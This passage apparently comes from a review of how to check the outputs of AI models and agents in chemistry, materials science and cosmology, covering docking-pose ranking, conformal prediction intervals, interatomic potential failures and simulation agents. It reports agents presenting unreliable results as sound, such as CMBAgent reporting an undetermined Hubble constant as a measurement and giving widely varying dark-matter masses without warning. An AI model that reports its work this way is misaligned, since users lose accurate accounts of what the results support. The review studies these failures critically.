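The protein, carbonic anhydrase 2, has a zinc ion in its active site, and many drugs that block it bind directly to the zinc. None of AgenticPosesRanker's tools gives a pose credit for binding to a metal, and metal bonds are not among the five types of contact it lists. The clash check leaves out metal ions, so it wouldn't flag a pose that runs into the zinc. The check for unpartnered polar atoms looks for partners only among the protein's own atoms, so a buried polar atom whose only partner is the zinc would count against the correct pose.

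This gap may explain the error. The agent also failed on the other carbonic anhydrase target, 4MLT, but two cases aren't enough to establish the cause. Khiari and colleagues similarly attribute the agent's errors in general to properties that the tools don't cover rather than to faulty reasoning.

Their evidence for sound reasoning is less convincing. GPT-5 had to state how much weight it gave each kind of measurement. For each measurement, Khiari and colleagues calculated how far the chosen pose stood out from the others:

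δ = ±(value for the chosen pose − average over all poses)/standard deviation

The sign is set so that a positive δ is favourable. The median correlation between the ranking of the stated weights and the ranking of the sizes of δ was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement, and it was similar for right and wrong choices. But a model that picked a pose first and then cited whichever measurements favoured it would also score highly. The comparison also ignores the sign of δ, so heavy weight on a measurement where the chosen pose was unusually bad would count as agreement.

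GPT-5 also had to rate its confidence as high, medium or low and list its uncertainties. For factor Xa, it chose the right pose with medium confidence. It noted that the strain energies looked inflated and that no pose was deeply buried. Both caveats concern measurements that the model had, and they apply to all the poses, so they don't favour one over another.

The prompt told the model to report low confidence when many poses had similar scores, so the rating depended on how clearly the measurements separated the poses. Under this rule, a wrong pose that leads on every measurement can still get a high confidence rating, even if the model lists many caveats below it. A property that no tool measures doesn't affect the rating unless the model accounts for it unprompted. Code around the model could limit the rating in such cases, for example by capping confidence at "low" whenever a metal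 ion is near the ligand and no tool scores metal binding.

### Physical checks

Physical validity checks assess whether a structure could exist. PoseBusters, a widely used set of these checks, tests for clashes, bonds of the wrong length or angle, and incorrect stereochemistry, in which atoms are joined in the right order but arranged wrongly in space, for example as a mirror image. Khiari and colleagues note that many deep-learning docking methods produce poses that fail these tests.

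Their own clash check uses the PoseBusters threshold. Each element has a standard radius r, and two atoms clash if the distance d between them satisfies

d < 0.75 × (r₁ + r₂)

A carbon atom has a radius of about 1.7 Å, so a carbon in the ligand clashes with one in the protein if they are less than 0.75 × 3.4 = 2.55 Å apart. The factor of 0.75 allows for atoms being slightly soft, and nearly all experimental structures pass at this setting.

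Such checks are fast enough to run on every pose, but they can't identify which of several possible poses is correct. For factor Xa, the correct pose had one clash, as did a pose 3.28 Å from the crystal structure, while another competing pose had none. If one of 20 poses is correct and a check rejects ten of the wrong ones, the chance of picking the correct pose at random rises only from 5% to 10%.

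A badly set threshold can make a check useless. AgenticPosesRanker labels any strain above 10 kilocalories per mole as "poor" and a likely sign of a docking error. In the cases that Khiari and colleagues describe in detail, the strain values ranged from 44 to 97, about ten times what surveys of crystal structures would suggest. The correct pose for factor Xa had a strain of 77.3, so code that rejected every "poor" pose would have rejected it too. Khiari and colleagues knew that the values were inflated and told GPT-5 to use them only to compare poses. A developer can find a bad threshold by running the check on experimental structures first, since a check that rejects most of them has the wrong threshold.

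Checks can also fail silently. AgenticPosesRanker uses the exposure of each ligand atom to find unpartnered polar atoms. If it can't match an atom's name, it assigns an exposure of 100 Å², which marks the atom as exposed and exempts it from the penalty for being unpartnered. Khiari and colleagues call this conservative, but it favours the pose. If no names matched, the penalty would be zero and the tool would rate the pose "excellent". Reporting how many atoms it couldn't check would let the agent detect this failure.

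### Simulation

Molecular dynamics tests whether a structure is stable. The simulation calculates the forces on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny distance and repeats this millions of times. Unlike AlphaFold2's final adjustment, it gives the atoms heat energy, so they can cross small energy barriers and leave a poor arrangement. When Makhatadze simulated the predicted structures with buried ionizable residues for 50 nanoseconds, the structures quickly rearranged and exposed those residues. He recommends a short simulation as a final check on every predicted structure.

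A simulation can expose an error without revealing the correct structure. Fifty nanoseconds is too short for most proteins to fold, and simulating a single chain could never show that the U1A variant forms groups of three. A wrong structure can also persist if the energy barriers around it are too high to cross during the simulation. The result also depends on the force field and on which ionizable residues are modeled as charged. Before using the check routinely, a developer would need to know how far correct structures drift in the same time, or the check may reject good predictions.

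Simulation takes much more compute than a clash check, so it makes sense to run it only on the few structures that pass the earlier tests. For factor Xa, GPT-5 suggested adding water and letting the top poses settle to a lower energy, and mutating residues in the binding site to confirm the contacts. AgenticPosesRanker stops after ranking the poses, so the user has to follow up on those suggestions. An agent that worked in a loop could run the calculations itself before reporting a pose.

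### Laboratory measurement

Laboratory work can catch errors that break no physical rule. *Evaluation of AI-Predicted GH11 Xylanase Models Against a Previously Unreported Experimental Structure* (2026) compared a new crystal structure of an enzyme with predictions from ESM, AlphaFold2, AlphaFold3 and RoseTTAFold. All the predictions had the right overall fold, but they also showed three residues near one end of the chain bonded to the neighbouring strand in a stable sheet. In the crystal, that end was disordered, with no single clear position. A validity check would not have flagged the error, because a sheet held together by hydrogen bonds is physically reasonable. Comparing the predictors would have made the error look correct, because they all agreed. The error matters because this part of the enzyme affects its activity and heat stability, and protein engineers often alter it.

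A measurement can be useful without producing a complete structure. For the U1A variant, the amount of helix and the number of chains that stick together were enough to show that all four predictions were wrong. But experiments cover only the proteins that someone has made and measured, a small fraction of those an agent can predict in a day.

Experimental structures can be wrong, because a person has to fit the atoms to the measured data. *AI-Predicted Model-Guided Rebuilding of the Experimental Structure of Mouse δ-Aminolevulinic Acid Dehydratase* (2026) re-examined an enzyme whose published structure fitted the X-ray data poorly at the active site. The main chain predicted by four AI models fitted the same data well. The AlphaFold2, AlphaFold3 and ESM models also correctly placed three cysteine residues to hold a zinc ion. An agent that compared these predictions with the published coordinates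 would have marked the better structures as wrong. Comparing both with the X-ray data would have shown which to trust.

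## Molecular and material property models: detecting inputs outside the training data

Many chemistry models return only a number, such as the solubility of a molecule or the energy of a crystal. With only a number, an agent can't run most of the physical checks that work for protein structures, such as looking for overlapping atoms. It can still check whether the input falls within the model's applicability domain.

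Chemical regulators met this problem long before anyone built agents. A quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity, from its structure, and a regulator may have to decide whether to rely on the prediction. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly high-income countries, agreed on what a regulator should know about such a model. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) ask for:

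- a defined endpoint, meaning the exact property and the kind of experiment that would measure it
- an unambiguous algorithm
- a defined applicability domain
- measures of how well the model fits its own data and how well it predicts new data
- an explanation of the mechanism, if possible

The notes to the principles explain that QSAR models need a defined domain because they simplify, so they are reliable only for certain chemical structures, physical properties and mechanisms of action. The notes don't prescribe a method for drawing the domain's boundary and recommend further work on it. OECD (2023) later added checklists for judging individual predictions and results that combine several predictions. An agent needs these checks on predictions more than checks on the model, because a sound model can still receive an unsuitable molecule.

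### Distance, disagreement and density

The most direct test measures how far a new molecule is from the training data. Chemists often describe a molecule by its fingerprint, a list of the small structural fragments it contains. If one molecule has 40 fragments, another has 45 and they share 35, their Tanimoto similarity is

35/(40 + 45 − 35) = 0.70

A developer can set a minimum similarity to the nearest training molecule and have the wrapper reject any molecule below it. Such tests are used because reliable predictions are generally limited to chemicals similar in structure to the training compounds (Todeschini, Consonni and colleagues, 2012, *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*).

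But two molecules can have similar fingerprints and behave differently. Many fingerprints ignore how atoms are arranged in space, so a molecule and its mirror image have the same fingerprint, although one may be a drug and the other inactive. A small structural change can also stop a molecule from binding to its target. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* that prediction errors depended only weakly on how similar a test molecule was to the examples the model had received. They split their data at random, which leaves few unfamiliar molecules in the test set, so similarity may predict errors better for molecules that are less like the examples.

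Another test uses an ensemble, which is a group of models trained for the same task. If they disagree about a molecule, at least some of them must be wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret. Let f₁, …, f_M be the predictions, f̄ their average and y the true value. Then

average of (fₘ − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + average of (fₘ − f̄)²

The last term is the models' disagreement, and the term before it is the error they all share. If three models predict 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 and the true value is 4.1, the standard deviation of their predictions is 0.08, but their average is off by 2.0. Models that learned from the same data can easily share an error like this. Ensembles of decision trees have a further weakness, because each tree predicts averages of its training values and so can't predict anything outside their range. Far from the training data, many trees may predict similar values near the edge of that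 range.

A density estimate shows how much training data lies in each region of the input space, and the test rejects inputs from regions with little data. It can detect a gap in the middle of the data, which a check of the minimum and maximum of each descriptor (a measured or calculated feature, such as mass) would miss. For example, if a model was trained only on small acids and large neutral molecules, a medium-sized weak acid might be within the range of every descriptor but in a region with no training examples.

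A density test can mislead when there are many descriptors. Suppose there are 100, each independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest where every descriptor is 0, and is e⁵⁰ times higher there than at a typical training molecule. But typical molecules are about √100 = 10 units from that point, and practically none are near it. An input with the average value for every descriptor therefore passes the test easily, even though it resembles nothing in the training data. A wrapper could create such an input by accident if it replaced missing descriptors with their averages.

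### A prediction interval from past errors

Unlike these tests, split-conformal prediction estimates how wrong a prediction might be, in the form of a prediction interval. It works with any model, even an inaccurate one. It needs a calibration set of molecules with measured values, which the developer kept out of training.

Let R₁, …, Rₙ be the model's absolute errors on the n calibration molecules and Rₙ₊₁ its unknown error on a new molecule. Assume that the n + 1 molecules are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Random draws from one population satisfy this. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so, ignoring ties,

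P(Rₙ₊₁ ≤ the k-th smallest calibration error) = k/(n + 1)

For an error rate of α, the wrapper uses the kth smallest absolute error among the n calibration molecules, where k is the smallest integer for which k/(n + 1) is at least 1 − α. With 19 calibration molecules and an error rate of 10%, k is 18, because 18/20 = 90%. If the 18th smallest absolute error is 0.9, the wrapper reports the prediction ± 0.9, so a predicted value of −3.2 becomes an interval from −4.1 to −2.3. With eight calibration molecules, even the largest error gives only 8/9 ≈ 89%, so the method cannot guarantee 90% coverage with a finite interval.

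The 90% coverage is an average over molecules. Suppose that 90% of molecules are easy to predict and the interval contains the true value for 95% of them, but for only 45% of the hard ones. Overall coverage is still 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, but for a user who works on the hard molecules, the interval misses the true value 55% of the time.

A developer can make the interval wider for harder molecules by dividing each calibration error by an uncertainty estimate σ for that molecule. If the 18th smallest ratio is 1.8, the interval is the prediction ± 1.8σ. Average coverage is still 90%, even if σ is badly calibrated, because the calibration errors correct its scale.

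### Why the best candidate is usually overestimated

An agent searching for a drug or a material breaks the exchangeability assumption because it scores many candidates and keeps those with the highest predictions, while the calibration set contains ordinary molecules. Keeping the highest predictions favours molecules that the model overestimates as well as good ones.

Suppose every candidate has the same true value and the model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The model then overestimates the candidate with the highest prediction by more as the search widens, on average by 0.77 among 10 candidates, 1.25 among 100 and 1.62 among 1,000.

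Real candidates differ. If their true values are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the errors are independent of them with standard deviation σ, then the average true value of molecules with prediction p is

μ + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (p − μ)

With μ = 5, τ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the fraction is 0.8. Among 1,000 candidates, the one with the highest prediction has a predicted value of about 8.6 on average, but a true value averaging 7.9. A large random calibration set would give a 90% interval of about ± 0.82, but that interval contains this candidate's true value a little less than 60% of the time.

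The overestimate would disappear if the model pulled its extreme predictions towards the mean by the right amount. A model may learn to do this for molecules like those it trained on, but a search for exceptional molecules often turns up ones unlike the training data.

Language models also choose candidates in biased ways. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how five language models chose batches of experiments on seven datasets, including proteins, catalysts and chemical reactions. The models' reasoning mentioned exploration in 92% of cases, but their choices clustered around candidates already in the prompt and avoided those whose results were most uncertain. A tool that supplied uncertainty estimates only partly corrected this. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, consistently avoided the best ligand in one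 of the reaction datasets. The molecules such an agent picks may pass a distance test, but they are still not a random sample, and each batch also depends on the results of earlier ones.

### Intervals for molecules that an agent has chosen

Conformal methods for design adjust for how the agent chooses molecules. One method weights each calibration molecule by how likely the agent is to choose such a molecule, divided by how likely it is to appear in the calibration set. The prediction interval must then cover 90% of the total weight, including the new molecule's weight.

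Suppose four of the same 19 calibration molecules are of a kind the agent favours and have a weight of 3 each, while the other 15 have a weight of 1 each. The new molecule is also of the favoured kind, so the total weight is 15 + 12 + 3 = 30, of which 90% is 27. The calibration weights add up to exactly 27, so the interval has to use the largest of the 19 errors instead of the 18th smallest. If the agent's preference is stronger and the favoured molecules have a weight of 5 each, the total is 40 and the target is 36, but the calibration weights add up to only 35. No finite interval is then justified, so the wrapper should not return one.

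The weights are easy to calculate if the agent draws from a fixed library with known probabilities that rise with the predicted score. Calibration molecules with high predictions then count for more, so the interval reflects the overestimates that are common among them. But if the agent always takes the single highest prediction, its selection doesn't overlap with the calibration data, and the weights can't correct for the difference. The method also fails if the selection probabilities are unavailable, as when a language model writes out its chosen molecules without them.

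A chemist may care less about intervals than about how many molecules on a shortlist will fail. Suppose that a useful molecule must have a value above c. For each candidate, calculate

p = (1 + number of calibration molecules at or below c that score at least as high)/(n + 1)

With m candidates and a tolerated failure rate of α, the chemist finds the largest k for which k candidates have p ≤ αk/m, and keeps those k. If 100 of 1,000 candidates outscore all but one of the useless molecules in a calibration set of 199, each has p ≤ 2/200 = 0.01. For α = 10%, the limit is 0.1 × 100/1,000 = 0.01, so the chemist can keep all 100 and expect at most about ten failures. This bound requires the calibration molecules to be exchangeable with the whole library before any selection, and it does not cover molecules that an agent has invented.

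A random audit avoids the need for weights. If an agent has chosen 119 molecules by any method, a laboratory can measure a random 19 of them. The other 100 are exchangeable with those 19, so the 18th smallest error among the 19 again gives a valid 90% interval for each of the 100. The guarantee fails again if someone then picks the best of the 100.

### Searching for failures that leaderboards miss

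A machine-learned interatomic potential (MLIP) predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on the atoms, which molecular dynamics simulations need. The force on an atom is the negative slope of the energy with respect to the atom's position. Developers usually train MLIPs on energies and forces from density functional theory (DFT), a much slower quantum-mechanical method (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026, *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*). Universal MLIPs are trained on many kinds of material and are meant to work on new ones with little or no retraining.

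Public leaderboards rank MLIPs by their average accuracy on fixed tests, so a model can score well and still fail in situations that no test covers. *MLIP Detective* (Okuno, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that looks for such failures. A lead agent uses a model's test results and a human-written list of eight physical constraints to propose a way the model might fail. It must write down what it expects to go wrong before it sees new evidence, so that it can't later present a chance anomaly as the predicted failure. Other agents then run simulations that take little compute, using the model and a committee of other MLIPs. At least one simulation must test whether the defect would matter in practice.

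The lead agent's instructions treat breaking an exact physical constraint as proof of an error, but disagreement with the committee as evidence only that at least one model is wrong. If every model has the same anomaly, the simulation itself is suspect. The lead agent can reject a suspected failure or pass it to a human expert, but it can't confirm one.

An early version of the system, running on Claude Opus 4.8, examined MACE-MPA-0, a widely known universal MLIP. Of the 36 cases in a test of how strongly molecules bind to metal surfaces, MACE-MPA-0 was most accurate for carbon monoxide on copper, within 0.04 electronvolts (eV) of experiment. But the test covered only the molecule's resting position. When an agent moved the molecule away from the surface, the predicted energy rose above its value for complete separation and then fell again, a barrier that the committee models did not show.

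The researchers recalculated the path with a more careful method and then ran DFT on 25 points along it. MACE-MPA-0 put the barrier at 0.208 eV, and DFT put it at 0.022 eV. For a process driven by heat, the rate falls exponentially with the height of the barrier. At room temperature, where the thermal energy is about 0.0259 eV, the difference of 0.186 eV would slow an approaching molecule's crossing by a factor of roughly

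exp(0.186/0.0259) ≈ 1,300

A simulation of molecules settling on copper could therefore be badly wrong even though the model's binding energy is excellent.

The current version of the system, running on Claude Opus 5, found a larger error in the same model. It compared the energy of an atom or molecule attached to a metal surface with the energy of the two parts on their own:

E(relative) = E(combined) − E(surface) − E(separate atom or molecule)

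A positive value means the attached state has the higher energy. For oxygen on nickel, the model gave +3.09 eV, although the oxygen atom stayed at a normal bonding distance. The agents then tested 14 metals with eight atoms and molecules. The value was positive for 27 of the 40 combinations of certain metals with oxygen or fluorine, and for none of the other 72.

The agents traced this to the training data. The database behind the model applies a correction to DFT energies for those combinations but not for others, so the model's training energies don't share a common baseline. To test this explanation, the agents used SevenNet-Omni, an MLIP that can be switched between settings for different training datasets. Switching to the setting for the mixed data raised the average relative energy by 4.8 eV in the suspect combinations and changed it by only 0.02 eV elsewhere. Other researchers had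 already reported the problem, so the human expert saw no need for new DFT calculations. Okuno and colleagues can't rule out that Claude's training data included those reports.

In another run, the agents reported that SevenNet-Omni predicts too much attraction between pairs of antimony, molybdenum or tungsten atoms that are far apart. No expert has checked this yet, and ordinary DFT is unreliable for some of these pairs. The agents rarely proposed kinds of failure that were not already on the human-written list. Okuno and colleagues have not yet compared the system with random search or with tests designed by experts, so it is unclear how much the agents' reasoning contributes.

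### Comparing language models with random search

In *Proof-Carrying Materials*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) did compare language models with random search, but on a simpler task. In each of its 200 attempts, a search method proposed a set of numbers describing a material, such as the atomic number of its heaviest element. A program then found the closest match among 5,000 known materials and checked whether the MLIP CHGNet had failed on it, judged mainly against DFT.

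| Search method | Attempts that found a failure | Different failing materials |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread points (Sobol sequence) | 87.0% | 138 |
| Random sampling | 86.0% | 123 |
| Fixed rules | 86.0% | 61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.5% | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5% | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 100.0% | 6 |

CHGNet counted as failing on 93.2% of the materials, so a high success rate at finding failures means little. The number of different failures found is more informative, and the language models found far fewer than random sampling did. They kept returning to materials with heavy elements and many components, much as the models in Akke and colleagues' experiments stayed close to what they had already seen. However, they found 36 materials that DFT classifies as stable and CHGNet as unstable, and that no other method had found.

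Basu and Chakraborty's estimate of how often CHGNet fails is less convincing. Their main result is that CHGNet misses 93% of the stable materials when used to filter 25,000 materials for stability. But in a separate test on 10,000 materials, where they trusted a material if the predicted forces were below a limit, CHGNet missed only 32%. Some of the errors are also suspiciously large. The reported error for a brass alloy is 10.49 eV per atom, about three times the energy that holds copper together as a solid. A mismatch in how the two energies were defined could produce an error that large even if CHGNet describes brass well.

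To confirm the failures, Basu and Chakraborty ran new DFT calculations on 20 materials. In the 18 where they could compare forces directly, the DFT forces were larger than CHGNet's by a median factor of 11.6. However, they had placed the atoms at positions generated by a formula, not at their positions in the real crystal. For brass, DFT gave a force of 557 eV per ångström, while forces in a relaxed crystal are close to zero. These calculations show that CHGNet is unreliable for extreme arrangements, which most users would never simulate, but they are much weaker evidence about ordinary brass. In MLIP Detective's copper example, by contrast, the DFT calculations used positions that a simulation would pass through.

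Basu and Chakraborty use the failures to define an envelope, a set of limits within which CHGNet should be reliable, and then generate computer-checkable proofs about it. The proofs establish that the conclusions follow from the stated assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. The envelope appears to be of little use. They report a precision of 7.2% for the 97 materials inside it, hardly better than the 6.8% for all 5,000 materials. If precision has its usual meaning, CHGNet was reliable for about seven of the 97. An envelope based on conformal prediction contained 1,924 materials and had a precision of 6.8%, the same as the overall rate.

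The same study also tested a warning signal that is related to ensemble disagreement and takes little compute. It shifted the atoms in 200 materials by about 0.01 ångströms several times and measured how much CHGNet's predictions varied. The correlation between this variation and failure was 0.039, practically zero. A model's predictions can be wrong for a structure even if they barely change when the atoms shift slightly.

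### Choosing a potential by its description

An agent often has to choose a potential before it can simulate anything. *An Agentic Orchestration of Atomistic Simulations* (Somasundaram, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chooses from the repository of interatomic potentials run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Most of these are older potentials, which use formulas fitted to a particular element or alloy. The user asked for copper's cold curve, which is its energy at different volumes at absolute zero. The agent ran a language model once for each of the repository's 101 copper potentials, to summarise how useful that potential would be based on metadata such as the abstract of the original publication and the results of standard calculations. Another language model read the summaries and chose a potential published in 2001.

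The choice was sensible because that potential's developers had tested it on compressed copper. An agent from another group, given the same request, picked a potential from 1986. Reading every entry also leaves a record that a person can check. One summary, for instance, described a deliberately "fictional" copper potential as useful for the task, but added that the potential's developers had tuned it to study certain crystal defects and that it might not match real copper well.

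But metadata only cover what people have tested. If nobody has tested a potential at the pressure or on the kind of surface the user wants to simulate, the agent can't learn from the abstract whether it works there. Even a good test result for a similar case may not help, as the copper barrier in MACE-MPA-0 shows.

Somasundaram and colleagues' benchmarks don't fill this gap. For aluminium, their agent and LAVA, an established simulation toolkit, both calculated a binding energy of −3.36 eV per atom. Because both used the same potential, the agreement shows that the agent ran the calculation correctly, not that the potential is accurate for aluminium. To test the potential, the agent could calculate the energy with DFT at a few of the volumes it needs and compare the results, which would be better evidence for the intended use than 101 summaries.

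### Whether language models know when they are wrong about molecules

Language models can also predict molecular properties without a domain model and state how uncertain they are. In October 2026, Busch and colleagues tested whether these stated uncertainties are useful. They gave seven recent language models between 30 and 1,000 molecules with measured values, then asked for a prediction and a standard deviation for each of 150 other molecules. They did this for four properties and trained eight conventional models on the same examples.

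In three of the four datasets, none of the test molecules appeared in seven large public collections of training text, so the language models probably couldn't recall the answers. Busch and colleagues measured how well the language models' stated uncertainty ranked their errors, using a correlation that is 1 if larger uncertainties always go with larger errors and 0 if there is no relationship. The correlation was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 and never above 0.46. The conventional models' uncertainty estimates ranked errors about as well.

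With 30 examples of lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water), Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a typical error of 0.60, compared with 1.17 for TabPFN, a model for tabular data. The gap narrowed with more examples. For molecules that block a coronavirus enzyme, however, TabPFN's uncertainty estimates were more useful than the language models'. With 60 or more examples, keeping only the least uncertain half of predictions reduced TabPFN's error by 33% to 51%, while the median reduction for the language models was 16% to 32%.

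The fourth dataset, on solubility, is public and old, and six of the seven models seemed to have memorised parts of it. Busch and colleagues calculated the ratio of Sonnet 5.5's errors to its stated standard deviations, which should be about 1. The ratio was 0.42 for molecules whose values at least one of the seven models had recalled, which means Sonnet 5.5 was too cautious about them. For molecules that none had recalled, it was 1.27, which means Sonnet 5.5 was too confident. A test that used only familiar molecules would miss this overconfidence.

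Busch and colleagues did not assess calibration on the other three datasets, so an agent shouldn't report a stated standard deviation as if it were a tested error bar. It could instead use the standard deviation as σ in a conformal interval, which scales σ using measured errors.

### Agents as a remedy for unfamiliar inputs

In the position paper *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (May 2026) present agents as the solution to inputs outside the training data. They argue that no amount of retraining can give a model facts that are missing from its data, or exact calculations that are beyond it, but an agent can look up the fact, run the calculation, ask a person or abstain. In their definition, an agent must recognise that an input is unfamiliar and in what way, choose a suitable response, use something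 outside the model, and check the result.

Wang and colleagues express the advantage in terms of sets. Let M be the inputs that a model can handle after any practical adjustment, and T those that some sequence of outside resources can handle. An agent can then reach M ∪ T, which is never smaller than M. They acknowledge that this is true by definition. It also means only that a successful sequence exists. The agent may not find it, just as an agent with six X-ray models, one of them correct, may not know which one to believe.

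Finding the sequence depends on recognising unfamiliar inputs, where the evidence is weakest. A model's stated uncertainties are a poor guide to which predictions have larger errors. Checks based on distance from the training data, disagreement between models, or the density of the training data can each miss an unsuitable input. Calling a domain model may only shift the problem to that model, because it also has an applicability domain, the range of inputs for which its predictions are reliable.

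Wang and colleagues concede that agents bring new kinds of failure but argue that these are easier to observe, because a person can inspect a tool's output. Inspection works for a retrieved document but less well for an energy barrier of 0.208 eV, which looks as plausible as one of 0.022 eV. Establishing the error in that case took a committee of other models, DFT calculations and human experts.

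One of Basu and Chakraborty's tests helps to show how much the benefit of extra DFT calculations depends on choosing where to use them. They simulated a search for stable materials among 647 candidates for converting heat into electricity, of which 488 were stable according to DFT. They found 253 of the stable materials by trusting any candidate for which either CHGNet or another MLIP, MACE, seemed reliable. Adding DFT calculations for 130 randomly chosen candidates raised the total to 296. Using a classifier trained to predict CHGNet's failures to choose the 130 instead raised it to 306, only 10 more than random selection.

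## Physics and chemistry simulations: runs that finish with a wrong result

Learned models, such as machine-learned interatomic potentials, tend to fail on inputs unlike their training data. A conventional simulator has no training data and solves known physical equations for the system described in its input. An agent writing that input may describe the wrong system, so the result can be wrong even if the simulator solves the equations accurately.

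A simulator's input is usually a text file or short program that specifies the geometry, the material properties, the state at the start (the initial conditions), what happens at the edges (the boundary conditions) and numerical settings such as the time step. A run that finishes shows that the simulator could read the input and that no value in it stopped the solver. If an agent gives a steel beam the stiffness of aluminium, the run finishes normally, but the simulated beam bends almost three times as far as it should.

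In *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026) tested whether input that a simulator can read is also correct. Eight language models wrote scripts for LAMMPS, a widely used program that simulates the motion of atoms. One program checked each script's grammar, another ran it for ten time steps, and an expert used a checklist to review the physical settings in the scripts that ran. In about a year, the share of scripts that passed the grammar check rose from 74% to 91%. On the hardest of three tasks, a simulated impact of one piece of niobium on another, only one of 80 scripts was fully correct.

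### Silent errors in astrophysics

Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, tested CMBAgent, an open-source agent system for cosmology, on 18 tasks. Fourteen of them used CAMB, a program that calculates what the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, should look like for given cosmological parameters. The agent had to write code that calls CAMB and saves a curve. Each run received the score

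score = (accuracy of the parameters) × (accuracy of the curve)

or 0 if it produced no usable file. The researchers compared the agent with and without access to CAMB's documentation, and also tested its backbone model, GPT-4o-mini, on its own. Each of the three attempted every task ten times.

| System | Runs with a usable file | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| CMBAgent with documentation | 96% | 0.85 |
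| CMBAgent without documentation | 62% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 9% | about 0 |

GPT-4o-mini alone nearly always failed visibly. The agent without documentation could rerun and correct its code, which removed most of the crashes but few of the errors that make a result wrong. In about 47% of its runs, the parameters were broadly right but the curve was wrong. These were about three quarters of the runs that produced a usable file, so discarding every failed run would still leave mostly wrong curves. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer language models may well make fewer of these errors.

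With documentation, the agent did well on most tasks but scored only 0.09 on one of them, Task 10. The task involved B-modes, a swirling pattern in the polarisation of the background light, whose strength varies with the multipole ℓ. A larger ℓ means a smaller patch of sky. Cosmologists write the strength either as C_ℓ or as

D_ℓ = ℓ(ℓ + 1)C_ℓ/2π

CAMB returns D_ℓ unless the code includes the option raw_cl=True. In most runs, the agent left out the option and saved D_ℓ where the task needed C_ℓ. At ℓ = 2 this makes little difference, because 2 × 3/2π ≈ 0.95. At ℓ = 1,000, the saved value is too large by a factor of

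1,000 × 1,001/2π ≈ 159,000

The curve's accuracy and the score are then both close to zero, even if every cosmological parameter is right. In every run, the agent also left out the part of the signal that comes from gravitational waves in the early universe. CAMB can't detect either mistake because each call is valid. According to Rawat and Flek, the documentation doesn't prescribe which units or further processing these quantities need, so having it didn't help the agent.

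In its other large failure, which scored 0.02, the agent correctly calculated how well one can remove gravitational lensing distortion at each ℓ, but then averaged the whole curve into a single number.

The remaining four tasks were complete research analyses, each attempted five times. One prompt asked for a fit of supernova data with two unknowns, the dark energy share of the universe and the Hubble constant H₀, which measures how fast the universe expands. Supernovae alone can't determine H₀, because multiplying it by f shifts every predicted distance modulus, a measure of distance based on brightness, by the same amount, 5 log₁₀ f. For example, raising H₀ from 70 to 73 shifts them all by 0.09 magnitudes, and assuming slightly fainter supernovae cancels the shift exactly.

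The agent estimated the dark energy share accurately. According to Rawat and Flek, its result for H₀ only reflected the range of 50 to 90 that it had allowed, yet it reported the result as a measurement. They call fitting H₀ a departure from the task, which is unfair because their own prompt asked for it. The agent's mistake was failing to warn the user that the data couldn't determine H₀, which it could have found by comparing the width of its result with the width of the allowed range.

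In another analysis, the agent estimated the mass of dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198. Its five answers ranged from 10^10 to 10^12.9 times the mass of the sun, a factor of about 800, and none came with a warning that the estimate was unreliable. In this case, repeating the analysis would have alerted a user to the problem.

### A negative reaction barrier

*Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models as agents with 75 specialised tools on 1,078 chemistry tasks. The best, GLM-5.3, scored 0.545 out of 1. On tasks that required quantum-chemical calculations, all 14 models made errors even in runs where every calculation finished within the time limit.

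One of these errors concerned a reaction barrier, the energy that molecules need in order to react:

barrier = E(transition state) − E(reactants)

A reaction's energy barrier is the energy needed to get from the reactants to the transition state, the highest-energy point on the easiest path to the products. An agent running on Nemotron-3.5-Lightning had to calculate the barrier for an SN2 reaction, in which one chemical group displaces another from a carbon atom. All six of its calculations completed, but it reported a negative barrier of −14.0 kilocalories per mole.

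A barrier can be negative, depending on the reference state, which is the arrangement from which the energy is measured. When a negative ion approaches a molecule, electrical attraction first lowers the energy, and the two form a loose complex. The energy then rises to the transition state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the complex lies 14 kilocalories per mole below the separated reactants and the transition state lies 3 below them. The barrier is then +11 measured from the complex and −3 measured from the separated reactants, and both values are correct. A negative barrier would be a contradiction only if it were measured from the complex, because the energy rises from there to the transition state.

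Mixing up the two reference states can therefore change the sign of a barrier without any error in the calculated energies. Liu and colleagues instead attribute the −14.0 to the basis set, the mathematical functions the program uses to describe the electrons. The extra electron on a small negative ion is loosely bound and spreads far out, and only wide-reaching "diffuse" functions describe it well. The agent had chosen a basis set without them, which makes the calculated energy of the separated ion too high. The error is smaller for the transition state because its charge is spread over more atoms, so subtracting the reactant energy gives a barrier that is too low.

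A similar case shows the size of the effect. DeepSeek-V4-Pro calculated the barrier for hydroxide reacting with fluoromethane, also without diffuse functions. In hartrees, the usual unit of energy in quantum chemistry, its result was

−215.23585 − (−75.65767 − 139.55791) = −0.02027

One hartree is 627.5 kilocalories per mole, so the barrier came out at −12.7 kilocalories per mole. The reference value is −2.7, so code that rejected every negative barrier would also reject the correct answer. The total energies look normal because the error of 10 kilocalories per mole is less than 0.01% of the total energy.

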